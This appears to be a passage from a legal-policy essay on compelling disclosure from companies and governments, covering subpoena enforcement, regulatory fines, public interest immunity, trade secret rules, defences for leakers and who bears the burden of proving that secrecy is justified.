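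Both men served their full sentences before the department changed its position. A criminal case can punish a witness and perhaps deter others, but it is a slow way to get evidence. The committee had dissolved in January 2023, more than a year before either man went to prison. Bannon did offer to testify around the time of his trial, so the prosecution put some pressure on him.

### Civil enforcement of Senate subpoenas

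Section 1365 of Title 28 gives the US Senate a better way to get documents. The Senate can vote to have its own lawyers ask a federal court in Washington to enforce a subpoena, without needing the Justice Department's approval. If the judge agrees and the holder of the documents still refuses, the holder is in contempt of court, and the judge can impose sanctions until it complies.

The Senate used this power against a technology company in 2016. A subcommittee had subpoenaed Backpage, a classified advertising website, in October 2015 to find out how it screened adverts for sex trafficking. Backpage's chief executive, Carl Ferrer, refused on free speech grounds, and in March 2016 the Senate voted 96–0 to go to court. A judge ordered him to comply that August. In a January 2017 report, the subcommittee used the company's internal documents and concluded that Backpage had edited adverts to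 conceal signs of crime.

The whole process took about 15 months, which is slow but quick enough to be useful. The 1994 Australian bill would have given a judge a similar power to order production.

However, the statute excludes federal officials who refuse in their official capacity, unless they rely on a purely personal privilege. It also applies only to the Senate. The House has sometimes sued on its own authority, but without a statute it must first persuade the courts that it has the right to sue.

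### Fines by regulators

Regulators can demand disclosure without a vote, and companies that ignore them usually run some risk. But a determined company can make the process long and unrewarding.

In February 2023 Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, sent Twitter a legal notice with questions about child sexual abuse material. The company left some questions blank and answered others incompletely or inaccurately. The gaps included how quickly it responded to reports of such material and how it looked for abuse in live video. In October 2023 the commissioner fined X Corp, Twitter's successor, A$610,500.

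X Corp argued that it did not have to answer because the notice had gone to Twitter Inc., which had ceased to exist in March 2023 when it merged into X Corp. The Federal Court rejected this in October 2024, and three judges dismissed an appeal in July 2025. This was the right result, since otherwise a company could avoid answering a notice by reorganising. But it took nearly two and a half years to establish that X Corp had been required to answer.

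The commissioner learned from the answers the company did give that, in the three months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the share of child abuse material it detected proactively in public posts fell from 90 to 75 per cent. The company said the rate had since improved. It gave these answers before it was fined, so they are evidence for the value of compulsory questions but not for the value of penalties.

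Ofcom, the British communications regulator, asked 4chan, an American message board, for its written assessment of the risk of illegal content, and later for its worldwide revenue. 4chan answered neither request. On October 13, 2025, Ofcom fined it £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days, for a total of at most £26,000. The maximum fine under British law is £18 million or a tenth of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

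4chan had already sued Ofcom in an American court that August, arguing that the demands violated the US constitution, and its lawyers said it would not pay. In March 2026 Ofcom fined it a further £520,000 for breaking its safety duties, mostly for failing to check users' ages. Larger fines make little difference if the company has no assets in Britain and does not intend to pay. Ofcom can ask a court to block a site in Britain, which might hurt 4chan more, but that would not get Ofcom a risk assessment either.

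The kind of material a regulator can demand also matters. As of July 2026, the eSafety Commissioner could demand information about how platforms enforced the under-16 ban but not documents, according to Japan Today's *Australian prime minister condemns delay of changes to child social media ban*. Internal emails are harder for a company to polish than answers it writes after it knows what the regulator wants. The government proposed adding a power to demand documents, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that an eight-week Senate inquiry into the bill would give platforms time to delete evidence.

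He had a point, though his own government had refused to give the Senate documents about the same ban. The bill would also have doubled the maximum fine for failing to exclude children, to A$99 million. David Shoebridge, a Greens senator, asked why the government wanted to double a fine that nobody had ever imposed. The document power looks more useful than the higher fine.

### Employees between an order and a superior

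Suppose a House orders an official to produce a file and the official's minister forbids it. The 1987 Act makes it a crime to use threats, bribes or other "improper means" to stop someone giving evidence, or to punish them for giving it, with up to six months in prison for reprisals. But a minister who cites public interest immunity and tells the official to withhold the file, without threatening them, has not obviously used improper means. An official who disobeys the minister may be protected from retaliation if they can prove the retaliation, but an official who obeys has no protection against the House.

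The Senate has taken retaliation fairly seriously. It found contempts in 1989 and 1993 after witnesses suffered for giving evidence, and another in 1998 after a university disciplined someone for communicating with a senator. But it imposed no penalty in any of the three cases. It is usually satisfied with an apology or other amends, which would do little to reassure an official who expected to lose their career.

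Legislatures rarely punish officials for obeying a superior, probably because doing so looks unfair. But in 1999 Western Australia's upper house fined a public servant $1,500 for failing to appear when summoned, and in 2021 Canada's House of Commons reprimanded the head of the public health agency for withholding documents about a laboratory.

American law is harsher on the subordinate. Navarro's lawyer argued that the case matters to every senior adviser who believes in good faith that executive privilege forbids them to comply. The worry is legitimate, because an adviser who misjudges the president's position can go to prison while the president faces no penalty. But Navarro is a poor example, since he could have appeared and claimed privilege over particular questions, and instead he stayed away and withheld the records.

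When a company holds the information, the simplest solution is to address the order to the company or its chief executive, not to the engineer who has the file. The Scotland Act partly does this by making directors and managers liable. But an engineer whom a committee summons personally still has to choose between obeying the committee and obeying the employer.

### Why companies are easier to compel in law

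A company lacks most of a minister's defences. Davis notes that in Britain the conventions that protect ministers and civil servants from committees do not apply to private bodies. A company director cannot invoke membership of the other House, as Australia's Treasurer did. In the United States, companies do not control the prosecutors, and the Senate's civil statute covers refusals by companies but excludes most refusals by government officials. A company usually cannot claim that its secrecy protects the workings of government, though it may have other sound reasons for it.

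One practical obstacle is that it is hard for a legislature to compel people who are abroad. A British committee could compel Ted Kramer only because he travelled to London. Irene Rosenfeld, who ran the American firm Kraft, refused to answer a Commons committee's questions in 2011 about Kraft's takeover of Cadbury. A legislature can summon a local subsidiary instead, but the subsidiary may not have the documents.

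Companies can also delay, often for longer than committees can wait. Davis describes some of these companies as powerful, rich and well advised. Committees have also needed formal orders more often. The Commons issued one summons between 1992 and 2007, and 11 or 12 between 2007 and 2019.

Delay also gives a holder time to destroy evidence. In 1934, a US Senate committee investigating air mail contracts learned that a witness had allowed relevant documents to be destroyed, and the Senate had him arrested. The Supreme Court held that the Senate could punish him even though the obstruction was over. Punishment may deter others, but it doesn't recover the evidence, so some courts instead presume that missing evidence would have hurt the party who withheld it.

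The penalties are often too small to deter refusal. In Australia, the maximum for a company is $25,000, which has not risen since 1987. Companies would find it much harder to treat repeated sanctions for defying a court order as a business expense.

### The subpoenas promised for 2027

These weaknesses will soon matter to American technology companies. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will control the committees from January 3, 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that their planned investigations include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants the heads of AI companies to testify under oath, according to Arab News' *Silicon Valley faces Democratic reckoning after betting on Trump*. Senator Ed Markey has joked about how many subpoenas Democrats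 would issue.

Robert Garcia, the incoming chair of the House Oversight Committee, has promised to question businesses that allegedly received favours through their ties to Trump. He says they will have "no choice but to respond" (Common Dreams, *Incoming House Oversight Chair Has Two Words for 'Trump Crime Family'*). According to the same article, Democrats are also expected to question Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic about their products.

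So far these are mostly statements of intent. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects lawmakers' promises, and its late November entries are letters, interviews and press statements, many of them about the chipmaker Nvidia and its sales to China. Congress has made broad demands of technology companies before. The Republican Jim Jordan subpoenaed 16 of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, for five years of communications about restricting what AI systems produce (Engadget, *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration*).

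The National Law Review's *Preparing for Congressional Oversight in the 120th Congress* suggests that if the administration resists disclosure, investigators may turn to companies and private citizens, who take a greater risk by refusing. A pre-election briefing by the law firm King & Spalding, *Where Do We Go From Here*, made a similar prediction.

But that risk depends on which chamber sends the subpoena. If an executive defies a House committee, any criminal referral goes to Trump's Justice Department, which has just spent months trying to undo two such convictions. It might prosecute an executive the president dislikes, but it is unlikely to prosecute one of his allies. If the department declined, Garcia's committee would have to sue without a statute authorizing the suit.

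A Senate committee can ask a court directly to enforce a subpoena. In the Backpage case, the court's order came ten months after the subpoena. At that pace, a subpoena issued in February 2027 would lead to an order in December, with a year left before the next Congress begins.

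## Secrecy claims and the public-interest defence

A holder can lawfully refuse a disclosure order on some grounds unrelated to harm, such as that the order is invalid or that the document contains a lawyer's confidential advice. The contentious ground is that disclosure would damage the public interest. Most of the law on this ground comes from lawsuits in which one side wanted government papers as evidence.

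Governments have made two kinds of secrecy claim. A contents claim concerns something in the particular document, such as the design of a submarine's hull. A class claim concerns the type of document, such as cabinet minutes, which the government wants to keep secret whatever they contain. Class claims are harder to test, because a judge does not refute one by reading the document and finding nothing dangerous in it.

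### From ministers' certificates to judicial balancing

In June 1939 the British submarine *Thetis* sank during trials in Liverpool Bay, and 99 men died. Relatives sued the builder, Cammell Laird, and asked for the submarine's plans and other papers. The minister in charge of the navy objected to their disclosure. In *Duncan v Cammell Laird* (1942) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a minister's objection was conclusive if it was in proper form. The minister could object because of what a document contained or because it belonged to a class of documents that should be kept secret.

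That result was easy to defend during a submarine war, but the rule was far broader than the case required. A minister could now withhold routine paperwork by certifying that officials would write less frankly if outsiders might read it, and no judge could check that claim.

*Conway v Rimmer* (1968) ended this arrangement in Britain. Conway, a probationary police constable, was tried for stealing a torch and acquitted. The force then dismissed him, and he sued his former superintendent for malicious prosecution. He wanted the reports his superiors had written about him, and the Home Secretary made a class claim over them. The House of Representatives Committee of Privileges summarised the decision as holding that courts had a duty to balance the public interest in secrecy against the public interest in the administration of justice, and could read the documents to do so. The judges read Conway's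 reports and ordered their disclosure, but accepted that some classes of document, notably cabinet minutes, were immune regardless of their contents.

Australia's High Court removed that exception in *Sankey v Whitlam* (1978). Danny Sankey, a Sydney solicitor, brought a private prosecution against the former prime minister Gough Whitlam and three of his ministers over the loans affair, which Kernot later cited in support of her bill. Sankey needed high-level government papers. The court held that no class of document was automatically immune and that judges must decide every secrecy claim. The type of document could still be a reason for secrecy, but was no longer enough by itself.

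*Commonwealth v Northern Land Council* (1993) showed how much weight courts can give to cabinet confidentiality. The Council, which represents Aboriginal landowners, was suing the federal government over a uranium mining agreement, and the Federal Court had ordered the government to produce notebooks recording cabinet discussions. The High Court reversed the order. It said courts should order production of such records only in exceptional circumstances, perhaps when they might be critical to a criminal prosecution or defence. Even then, the judge should read them first and release only material that was crucial to deciding the case. Cabinet records therefore have no absolute immunity, but they are almost immune in an ordinary civil case.

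All four cases concerned litigation, and Australian governments were slow to make any similar concession to parliament. In 1972, four years after *Conway*, federal Attorney-General Ivor Greenwood and the Solicitor-General still supported treating a minister's certificate as conclusive before parliamentary committees, though Greenwood later changed his mind. In 1975, officials refused, on ministers' instructions, to answer the Senate's questions about the loans affair. A majority of the Senate's privileges committee found the instructions valid, while the minority thought the Senate should decide.

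In *Egan v Chadwick* (1999), the New South Wales Court of Appeal held that the state's upper house could demand documents even if the government claimed public interest immunity. The majority made an exception for documents that would reveal cabinet's deliberations, because they thought disclosure would undermine ministers' collective responsibility. A legislature with this power can get ordinary government papers more easily than a litigant can, but it has no such advantage with records of cabinet's discussions.

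The judges' balancing test is also harder to apply to a parliamentary inquiry than to a lawsuit. In a lawsuit, the judge knows what the parties are arguing about and can estimate how much a document would help. An inquiry may not be confined to a defined dispute. *Parliamentary Inquiries and Government Witnesses* quotes an English judge who said in 1845 that the House of Commons may inquire into "everything which it concerns the public weal for them to know", and may decide for itself what that includes. A judge can estimate the harm of disclosing a document about equally well in either setting, but the harm of withholding it from a committee is much harder to estimate.

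### Open tests, lists and deadlines

Under the two-part defence in the 1994 bill, a judge weighed whatever harm the defendant could show against the needs of the inquiry. An open test like this can deal with a danger that nobody foresaw when parliament passed the law. However, neither side knows the outcome until the judge rules, which is why Morris and Lindell wanted a list.

A closed list limits the holder to named grounds. Japan's *Law for the Oath, Testimony, etc, of Witnesses at the Diet* (1947), as first enacted, allowed a witness before the national parliament to refuse evidence only on specified grounds borrowed from the code of civil procedure, with separate rules for official secrets. A more recent example comes from South Korea, where the legislature voted in August 2026 to change competition law to help companies that sue over unfair trading. As Kim, in *손해배상 소송에 공정위 자료 제출 의무화…피해기업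 입증 쉬워진다*, explains, the Fair Trade Commission will have to give a court its case files on request if a party cannot reasonably get the evidence elsewhere. The changes take effect one year after the government formally publishes them, and they exempt several kinds of material:

- material connected with companies' voluntary confessions
- the Commission's own documents, unless its published decision cites them
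- anything that another law makes confidential
- trade secrets, with an exception

The list is easy to apply, and a company can tell in advance roughly where it stands. But most of its items are class claims, so the Commission can withhold its own working papers even if their release would harm nobody. A drafter can avoid this by adding a harm test to each item, although this brings back some of the uncertainty the list was supposed to remove.

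Article 4 of South Korea's law on testimony before its National Assembly bars present and former officials from refusing to testify, and state agencies from withholding documents, merely because the information is an official secret. The responsible minister can prevent disclosure only by explaining, within five days of the demand, that the information is a state secret about military matters, diplomacy or relations with North Korea, and that its release could clearly have a grave effect on national security.

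If the Assembly does not accept the explanation, it can vote to demand a statement from the prime minister that disclosure would damage vital national interests. When the Assembly is not sitting, the relevant committee can vote instead. If the prime minister does not issue the statement within seven days, the official or agency must comply.

So the government has at most 12 days to justify itself, plus the time the Assembly takes to vote. In the Australian dispute over the social media ban, by contrast, Senator Payman responded to a refusal in December by planning a new deadline in February.

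The rule on silence is the best part of the design. Harry Evans had worried that a minister might make no claim under McCarry's 14-day scheme. Under the Korean law, a minister who makes no claim loses the right to secrecy. The official might still refuse, but could not use official secrecy to justify it.

However, no judge is involved, and if the prime minister does issue the statement, the Article gives the Assembly no way to test whether it is true. This comes close to the rule in *Duncan*, except that a senior politician has to make the claim publicly after a subordinate's explanation has failed to persuade the legislature. That requirement will discourage casual claims, but not claims by a government that would rather accept brief bad publicity than release a damaging file.

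Japan's 1947 law has the same structure and weakness. The agency must give reasons, and if these do not satisfy the House or committee, it can request a statement from the whole cabinet that disclosure would "adversely affect vital national interests". The witness must give the evidence unless the cabinet issues this statement within ten days, in which case the witness may not give it.

### Trade secrets, security and personal data

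These tests are poorly suited to companies, because a company that fears a competitor is protecting its owners, while a minister at least claims to speak for the public. To show the public harm that the 1994 bill required, Tarn Chemicals might have argued that companies would stop running safety tests if rivals could read the results. That argument is hard to check and would apply to almost any document.

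South Korea's legislature tried to abolish the commercial ground for refusing disclosure in a bill amending the testimony law, which it passed on 28 November 2024. According to *<국회에서의 증언·감정 등에 관한 법률> 개정안의 주요 내용 및 기업에 미치는 영향* (2024), a briefing for companies by the law firm Shin & Kim, the existing law had no specific rule on trade secrets or personal data, and in practice holders of such information cited its secrecy to refuse disclosure. The bill would have ended these refusals without exception. It would also have set prison terms of one to five years, or a fine, for hiding or destroying documents.

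Han Duck-soo, the acting president, vetoed the bill that December. ABC News' *South Korea's acting leader vetoes opposition-sponsored bills, deepening political strife* reports that he thought it would probably infringe people's privacy, and that business leaders feared leaks of key technology. The opposition Democratic Party said the Assembly needed the bill to find out the full details of President Yoon's martial law decree. But the Assembly had passed it five days before the decree, so that cannot have been the original reason. An attempt to override the veto failed in January 2025.

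The competition law of 2026 shows that a trade secret can be disclosed to a limited audience. Once the changes take effect, the Fair Trade Commission will have to produce a trade secret if a court finds it essential to proving the claimant's loss. The court will be able to limit which parts people see and who sees them, and to forbid the parties to use the secret for anything else. If the only choice were between disclosure to a whole legislature and no disclosure, I think Han would have the better argument about trade secrets.

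Security is a better ground for secrecy than commercial harm, because the potential victims are members of the public. It is also easier for a company to exaggerate, since a regulator will be nervous about dismissing a warning of terrorism. One answer is to compare the facts an attacker would need with those the neighbours need. Tarn's neighbours need to know how far the gas could travel and whether it would reach the school, but they have much less use for the number of the weakest tank or the position of its valves. The two sets of facts overlap, since a large enough danger zone makes a plant a more attractive target, but Tarn could usually release a good part of the report without helping a saboteur much.

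Personal data is normally the weakest reason for withholding a whole document, because the holder can remove details such as the names of workers who took part in a test without changing the results. The exceptions are groups so small that readers could identify the members without names, and inquiries into what particular people did, where the names are necessary.

### Chemical secrets under US law

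Section 14 of the Toxic Substances Control Act deals with commercial secrets in much more detail than any of these laws. Its present form dates mainly from 2016, when Congress amended it. Before then, companies claimed confidentiality freely. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2005 that about 95 per cent of notices about new chemicals contained a confidentiality claim, and that the EPA lacked the resources to challenge many of them.

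Besides claiming that disclosure would harm its competitive position, a company submitting information must now state that it has taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret, that no other federal law requires disclosure, and that it has reason to believe a rival could not easily discover the information by taking the product apart. To conceal a chemical's exact identity, Tarn would also have to supply a generic name that described the chemical's structure, so that the public could learn roughly what kind of substance it was.

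For many claims the company must also substantiate these points, which in practice means answering the EPA's questions in writing. Congress exempted some information from this step, including details of manufacturing processes, sales figures and customer names. Companies almost always have a good reason to keep such facts from competitors, so checking every claim would waste the agency's time.

The EPA then has 90 days to review the claim. It must review nearly all claims to conceal a chemical's identity, but only a representative sample of at least a quarter of the others. If it rejects a claim, it gives reasons and normally 30 days' notice before releasing the information. The company can sue during that period, and the EPA generally cannot disclose anything until the court rules. If the EPA misses its deadline, the claim stands. Delay therefore favours secrecy, whereas under the Korean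 testimony law it favours disclosure.

I think the American choice is reasonable for a company that has met all its legal obligations, because the delay is not its fault. But an understaffed agency's inaction can give weak secrecy claims lasting protection.

The ten-year limit reduces that danger. The EPA must warn the company at least 60 days before protection runs out, and the company must justify an extension at least 30 days before. Each extension can last up to ten years, and the Act does not limit their number, so a company could keep a secret indefinitely, but it would have to defend the claim at least once a decade. Protection for the information that Congress exempted from substantiation does not expire in this way.

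Section 14 also settles some conflicts between commerce and safety in advance. Its exception for health and safety studies extends to chemicals not yet on sale if the Act requires testing or a notice to the EPA. A company can't keep the results of a toxicity study secret by showing that disclosure would reduce its sales, however large the loss. If the agency bans a chemical, most protection for information about it presumptively ends. The agency must also disclose a valid secret if it decides that disclosure is necessary to protect health or the environment from an unreasonable risk.

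This is a better model for companies than the 1994 bill's open test. Congress largely weighed trade secrets against health when it wrote the law, so officials reviewing thousands of claims do not have to do so each time. This works because chemical regulators have decades of experience with toxicity studies and know which facts the public tends to need. In a newer field, legislators might define the categories badly.

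It also has a gap that matters to Tarn, because section 14 protects commercial information and sabotage is not a commercial harm. A study of how poisonous the gas is would clearly be a health and safety study, but it is less clear whether a map of where a cloud would drift counts as one. If it does, Tarn would need some other law to keep the map from a saboteur. Congress had to fix a similar problem in 1999 for the plans that plants filed under clean air law.

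### Defences for leakers

A person who refuses to disclose information argues that disclosure would do more harm than good, while a leaker argues the opposite about a disclosure already made. A judge who rules on a refusal can therefore still keep the information secret, but the judge in a leaker's trial can only decide whether to punish the leaker.

British law gives leakers from the intelligence services no public-interest defence. David Shayler worked for MI5, the domestic security service, from 1991 to 1996, and then passed about 30 documents to *The Mail on Sunday*, some classified top secret. According to the England and Wales Court of Appeal's *Shayler, R v* (2001), the newspaper paid him a substantial sum. He left the country the day before it published its articles, and returned three years later to face charges under the Official Secrets Act 1989. He said he had acted in the public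 interest, and wanted a jury to judge him.

The trial judge, Mr Justice Moses, ruled before the trial that the Act did not allow this defence. The prosecution had to prove only that Shayler had belonged to the service, that he had disclosed material he held because of his job, and that he had no lawful authority to do so. He did not deny belonging to the service, and the articles made the disclosure hard to dispute, so the ruling left a jury with almost nothing to decide. The Court of Appeal upheld it, and the House of Lords dismissed Shayler's final appeal in *R v David Michael Shayler* (2002).

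Parliament had deliberately left the defence out. The government rejected it in its policy paper, partly because it would make the law less clear, and members defeated an amendment to add it. The Act is also stricter on intelligence officers, who commit an offence by making any unauthorised disclosure, whereas for most other officials the prosecution must prove that a leak about intelligence was damaging. One reason for the stricter rule was that proving damage in court might reveal even more sensitive information. This is another class claim, but it affects whether someone goes to prison rather than whether a litigant gets a document.

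Moses thought the restriction fair because the Act leaves officers free to take a complaint to a minister, a civil servant or the police, ask for permission to disclose more widely, and challenge a refusal in court. The Court of Appeal admitted that Shayler would probably never have been given permission to disclose what he gave the press. That is a serious weakness in the argument, although a system that let officers publish whenever they distrusted their superiors would have worse problems.

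Section 15 of Canada's secrecy statute, now called the *Foreign Interference and Security of Information Act*, gives a limited public-interest defence to people permanently bound to secrecy. They must prove that they acted in the public interest. This requires that they acted to reveal a crime they reasonably believed someone had committed, was committing or was about to commit while working for the government, and that the public interest in disclosure outweighs the public interest in secrecy. In weighing the two, the court considers factors including the seriousness of the crime, the harm done, and whether the person disclosed more than necessary.

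Before the court can weigh the public interest, the leaker must have raised the matter inside government, and then with an independent review body, and received no response within a reasonable time. This requirement does not apply if the disclosure was necessary to prevent death or grievous bodily harm. An officer who goes straight to a newspaper about anything less urgent therefore cannot use the defence. But the requirement gives the agency a reason to answer complaints, which the British Act does not.

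### Britain's intelligence agencies and the duty of candour

Keir Starmer was one of Shayler's barristers in the Court of Appeal. As prime minister, he introduced a bill that would punish officials for concealing information rather than for disclosing it. The Public Office (Accountability) Bill is better known as the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 football stadium disaster that killed 97 Liverpool supporters and which the police falsely blamed on the fans.

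The bill would require public authorities and officials to act with candour, transparency and frankness in inquiries and investigations. According to Roberts in *Transparency and Trust*, this includes volunteering relevant information and correcting mistakes. Mondaq's *The Hillsborough Law Bill* explains that the duty also covers some private companies. For example, a company that supplied a public authority with faulty software might have to be candid with the inquiry if the fault seriously affected members of the public.

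The hardest question has been what MI5 and the other intelligence agencies may withhold. In January 2026 the government proposed to apply the duty to individual intelligence officers, but only if the head of their service approved. Campaigners objected that agency chiefs could then use vague national security claims to hide serious failures. Andy Burnham, then mayor of Greater Manchester, and Steve Rotheram, mayor of the Liverpool region, said the proposal "creates too broad an opt-out", according to The Independent's *Hillsborough Law amendment pulled amid fears over opt-out for spies*.

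The campaigners were right that the proposal would have given an agency chief much the same power that *Duncan* gave a minister, in cases where the agency's own conduct might be at issue. The culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, acknowledged this danger. She cited the inquiry into the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, in which she said the security services had been able to withhold information and present an inaccurate picture for a very long time. The government's concern was also legitimate, because officers often hold information that others gave them in confidence, and an inquiry cannot protect a source whose identity has already leaked.

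The government withdrew the amendment, and on 19 January it postponed the bill's remaining stages in the House of Commons. MPs backed the bill unanimously on 14 July (The Irish Times, *Hillsborough law on transparency in public office unanimously backed by UK MPs*, 2026). By then Burnham was about to succeed Starmer as prime minister. The bill then went to the House of Lords (Civil Service World, *Duty of candour*, 2026). Mondaq notes that the Commons had amended the provisions on the intelligence agencies, and lists the agencies among the bodies the bill covers.

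Klarenberg reports in *Leaked emails*, an article for the partisan website The Grayzone, that the bill finished its committee stage in the Lords on 21 October 2026. The Lords still had to vote on the bill and could amend the provisions on the agencies again. Klarenberg also alleges that MI5 secretly lobbied for an exemption, but relies on leaked emails whose authenticity is unconfirmed.

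## Who must prove that secrecy is justified

The burden of proof matters only when a secrecy claim is neither plainly good nor plainly bad. Such claims are probably common in court, because the parties have more reason to settle a dispute when they can predict the result.

### Ten documents

Suppose Tarn Chemicals refuses to hand over ten documents. A judge reads them in private and estimates the probability that secrecy is justified for each one: 0.02, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.45, 0.5, 0.55, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.97. No real judge would be so precise.

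If Tarn has to prove justification on the balance of probabilities, it must disclose six of the ten documents, including the one at exactly 0.5, because a tie goes against the party with the burden. If a prosecutor instead has to disprove justification beyond reasonable doubt, Tarn must disclose only the document at 0.02, assuming that any probability of 0.05 or more leaves a reasonable doubt. Courts give no such figure, and *13.2 Standard of proof*, part of the Attorney-General's Department's guide to Australia's federal Criminal Code, says judges should neither explain nor define the standard to juries.

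If the judge's estimates are accurate, they also show how often each rule would lead to a wrong decision. For the six documents that Tarn discloses under a reversed burden, the probabilities that secrecy is justified add up to 1.57, so on average one or two of the six should have stayed secret.

| Who must prove what | Documents disclosed | Wrongly disclosed, on average | Wrongly withheld, on average |
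|---|---|---|---|
| Holder proves justification on the balance of probabilities | 6 | 1.57 | 0.88 |
| Other side disproves it on the balance of probabilities | 5 | 1.07 | 1.38 |
| Prosecutor disproves it beyond reasonable doubt | 1 | 0.02 | 4.33 |

The criminal rule produces the most mistakes, nearly all of them in favour of secrecy. It makes sense only if wrongly disclosing a document is far worse than wrongly withholding one. If the probability that secrecy is justified is 0.05, secrecy is 19 times as likely to be unjustified as justified, so the judge should protect the document only if disclosing a genuine secret does at least 19 times as much harm as withholding a document that should be public. That may be true of a map showing a saboteur which tank to attack, but it is hard to believe of the minutes of a budget meeting.

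In a criminal trial, however, the judge also decides whether Tarn is guilty. Under section 11A of the 1994 bill, a judge who was not persuaded that secrecy was justified would have convicted the company and ordered it to produce the document. A reversed burden is much easier to defend for disclosing documents than for deciding guilt, because many people would let 19 guilty defendants go free to avoid convicting an innocent one, but fewer would keep 19 harmless documents secret to protect a sensitive one.

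### Reversed burdens in British and Canadian courts

The defendant in *R v Lambert* (2001) received seven years in prison for possessing cocaine with intent to supply it. He said he had not known he had drugs, but under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 he had to prove this. Lord Steyn, who heard his appeal in the House of Lords, objected that such a rule forces a court to convict even when the defendant's story is as likely to be true as false. The same objection applies to the document with a 0.5 probability that its secrecy is justified.

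The Law Gazette reported that, according to the House of Lords, the Human Rights Act 1998 allowed judges to read the drug law as imposing only an evidential burden, which made it compatible with the presumption of innocence in the European Convention on Human Rights. But the defendant lost because the majority held that the Act did not apply to events before it came into force. As Oxford University Press' *Chapter 1 Interactive key cases* notes, the ruling on the burden was therefore not strictly binding on later courts.

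Three years later the same court decided two more appeals together, reported in ICLR's *Sheldrake v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2004). Sheldrake's case concerned being in charge of a car while over the alcohol limit. The accused has a defence if he proves that he was not likely to drive it. The other case concerned membership of a banned terrorist organisation. The accused had a defence if he proved that he had joined before the ban and had taken no part in the group's activities since.

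The judges upheld the legal burden on the driver but placed only an evidential burden on the terrorism defendant. They thought the driving offence served a legitimate purpose, preventing deaths and injuries, and that the driver was much better placed than a prosecutor to show what he was likely to do.

According to the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Burden of Proof* (2019), Lord Bingham listed several considerations relevant to reversing the burden of proof, including the defendant's opportunity to rebut the presumption, the importance of what was at stake and the difficulty the prosecutor would otherwise face. He refused to offer a rule of thumb, and warned that a reversed burden can be seriously unfair if it leads to a conviction for conduct that was not blameworthy.

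*Sheldrake* gives a reversed secrecy burden less support than it first appears to. A driver knows his own plans and only has to give evidence about his own behaviour, whereas Tarn would have to predict what strangers would do with its report. Tarn knows its plant better than any prosecutor does, but it may know less about saboteurs than the police do. A company that withheld a dangerous document has arguably done the right thing, and convicting it because it could not prove the danger would be the injustice that Lord Bingham described.

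Canadian courts start from a stricter rule. The Narcotic Control Act presumed that anyone who possessed a drug intended to traffic in it unless they proved otherwise. Trafficking carried a maximum penalty of life in prison. According to LawNow, David Oakes said his drugs were for pain after a workplace accident and his cash came from a workers' compensation cheque. In *R v Oakes* (1986), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down the presumption. According to the summary in vLex's *R. v. Oakes*, the presumption violated the right to be presumed innocent and was not a reasonable limit on that right in a free and democratic society.

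The presumption in *Oakes* was especially bad because it removed the need to prove part of the crime. Anyone found in possession of drugs was presumed to intend to traffic them, though many people possess drugs without selling them. Under section 11A, a prosecutor would still have had to prove that a House or committee made a lawful order and that Tarn disobeyed it. But two years after *Oakes*, in *R v Whyte*, Chief Justice Dickson said that a law violates the presumption of innocence whenever an accused must prove some fact on the balance of probabilities to avoid conviction. The 1994 bill's defence required such proof, so a Canadian government would have had to justify it as a reasonable limit, while a British court would have asked whether it was proportionate.

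### Australia's Criminal Code

Australian judges have less power to relieve a defendant of a reversed burden. In *Momcilovic v The Queen* (2011), the High Court considered a Victorian law that treated anyone occupying premises as possessing the drugs found there, unless they satisfied a court otherwise. The court held that this imposed a legal burden, and Chief Justice French said that the law's wording made it impossible to read down. The Australian Law Reform Commission says that the federal constitution does not prevent parliament from reversing the burden on some elements of an offence. So the Australian parliament could probably have enacted the 1994 bill's defence without difficulty over the reversed burden.

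For federal crimes, however, section 13.4 of the Criminal Code creates a strong default against placing a legal burden on the defendant, because it requires express wording to do so. Even a statement that the defendant bears "the burden of proof" is not enough, according to the Attorney-General's Department. The Department's *13.3 Evidential burden of proof* explains that a defendant can meet an evidential burden with evidence suggesting a "reasonable possibility" that the defence applies, and that evidence from the prosecution or the court also counts. In a secrecy case, the document itself might be enough. If it described Tarn's weakest tank, for example, Tarn would not need to add much.

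The Code came into operation in 1997, after the Senate abandoned the 1994 bill. Under the Code, the bill's public-interest defence would have carried a legal burden, because the bill required the defendant to prove it. But the bill also excused anyone who disobeyed an order with a "reasonable excuse", and under section 13.3 a reasonable excuse normally carries only an evidential burden. Tarn would have had a strong incentive to call its fear of sabotage a reasonable excuse. A court would probably have rejected this argument, since the bill dealt with harm to the public interest separately, but anyone drafting a modern version should rule it out explicitly.

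Careless drafting can also put the burden back on the prosecution. An Australian law against cigarette advertising on television made an exception for accidental or incidental appearances. In *DPP v United Telecasters* (1990), the High Court treated this exception as part of the definition of the broadcaster's duty, so the prosecution had to prove that it did not apply. If a law required companies to produce "every document whose disclosure would not harm the public interest", a court might make the prosecution prove that disclosure would do no harm.

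Government policy also discourages reversing the burden of proof. The Attorney-General's Department's *Guide to Framing Commonwealth Offences, Infringement Notices and Enforcement Powers* advises departments on drafting crimes, and parliamentary committees use it to assess government proposals. Under the Senate Standing Committee for the Scrutiny of Bills' *Guidelines* (2022), a bill that reverses the burden should come with an explanation that addresses, in particular, whether the matter is peculiarly within the defendant's knowledge, and whether the prosecution would need much more effort and money to disprove it than the defendant would need to prove it. The Parliament of Australia's *Principle (h)*, which covers regulations and similar instruments, repeats this test and calls for a much stronger justification if the burden is legal.

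Section 11A meets only part of the test. Tarn knows what is in its report, how its plant works and what its competitors have already discovered. The prosecutor acts for a House that has not read the report, and may not be allowed to read it before the judge rules. It therefore seems reasonable to ask Tarn to prove that disclosure would do harm.

But the bill also required the defendant to prove that the needs of the inquiry did not outweigh the harm. Only the committee's members know what information they already have, what they intend to ask next and whether a summary would be enough. Tarn would have had to show that the committee could manage without the report, even though Tarn knew almost nothing about the committee's plans. A better law would require the holder to prove the harm and the committee to prove its need.

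### For and against reversal

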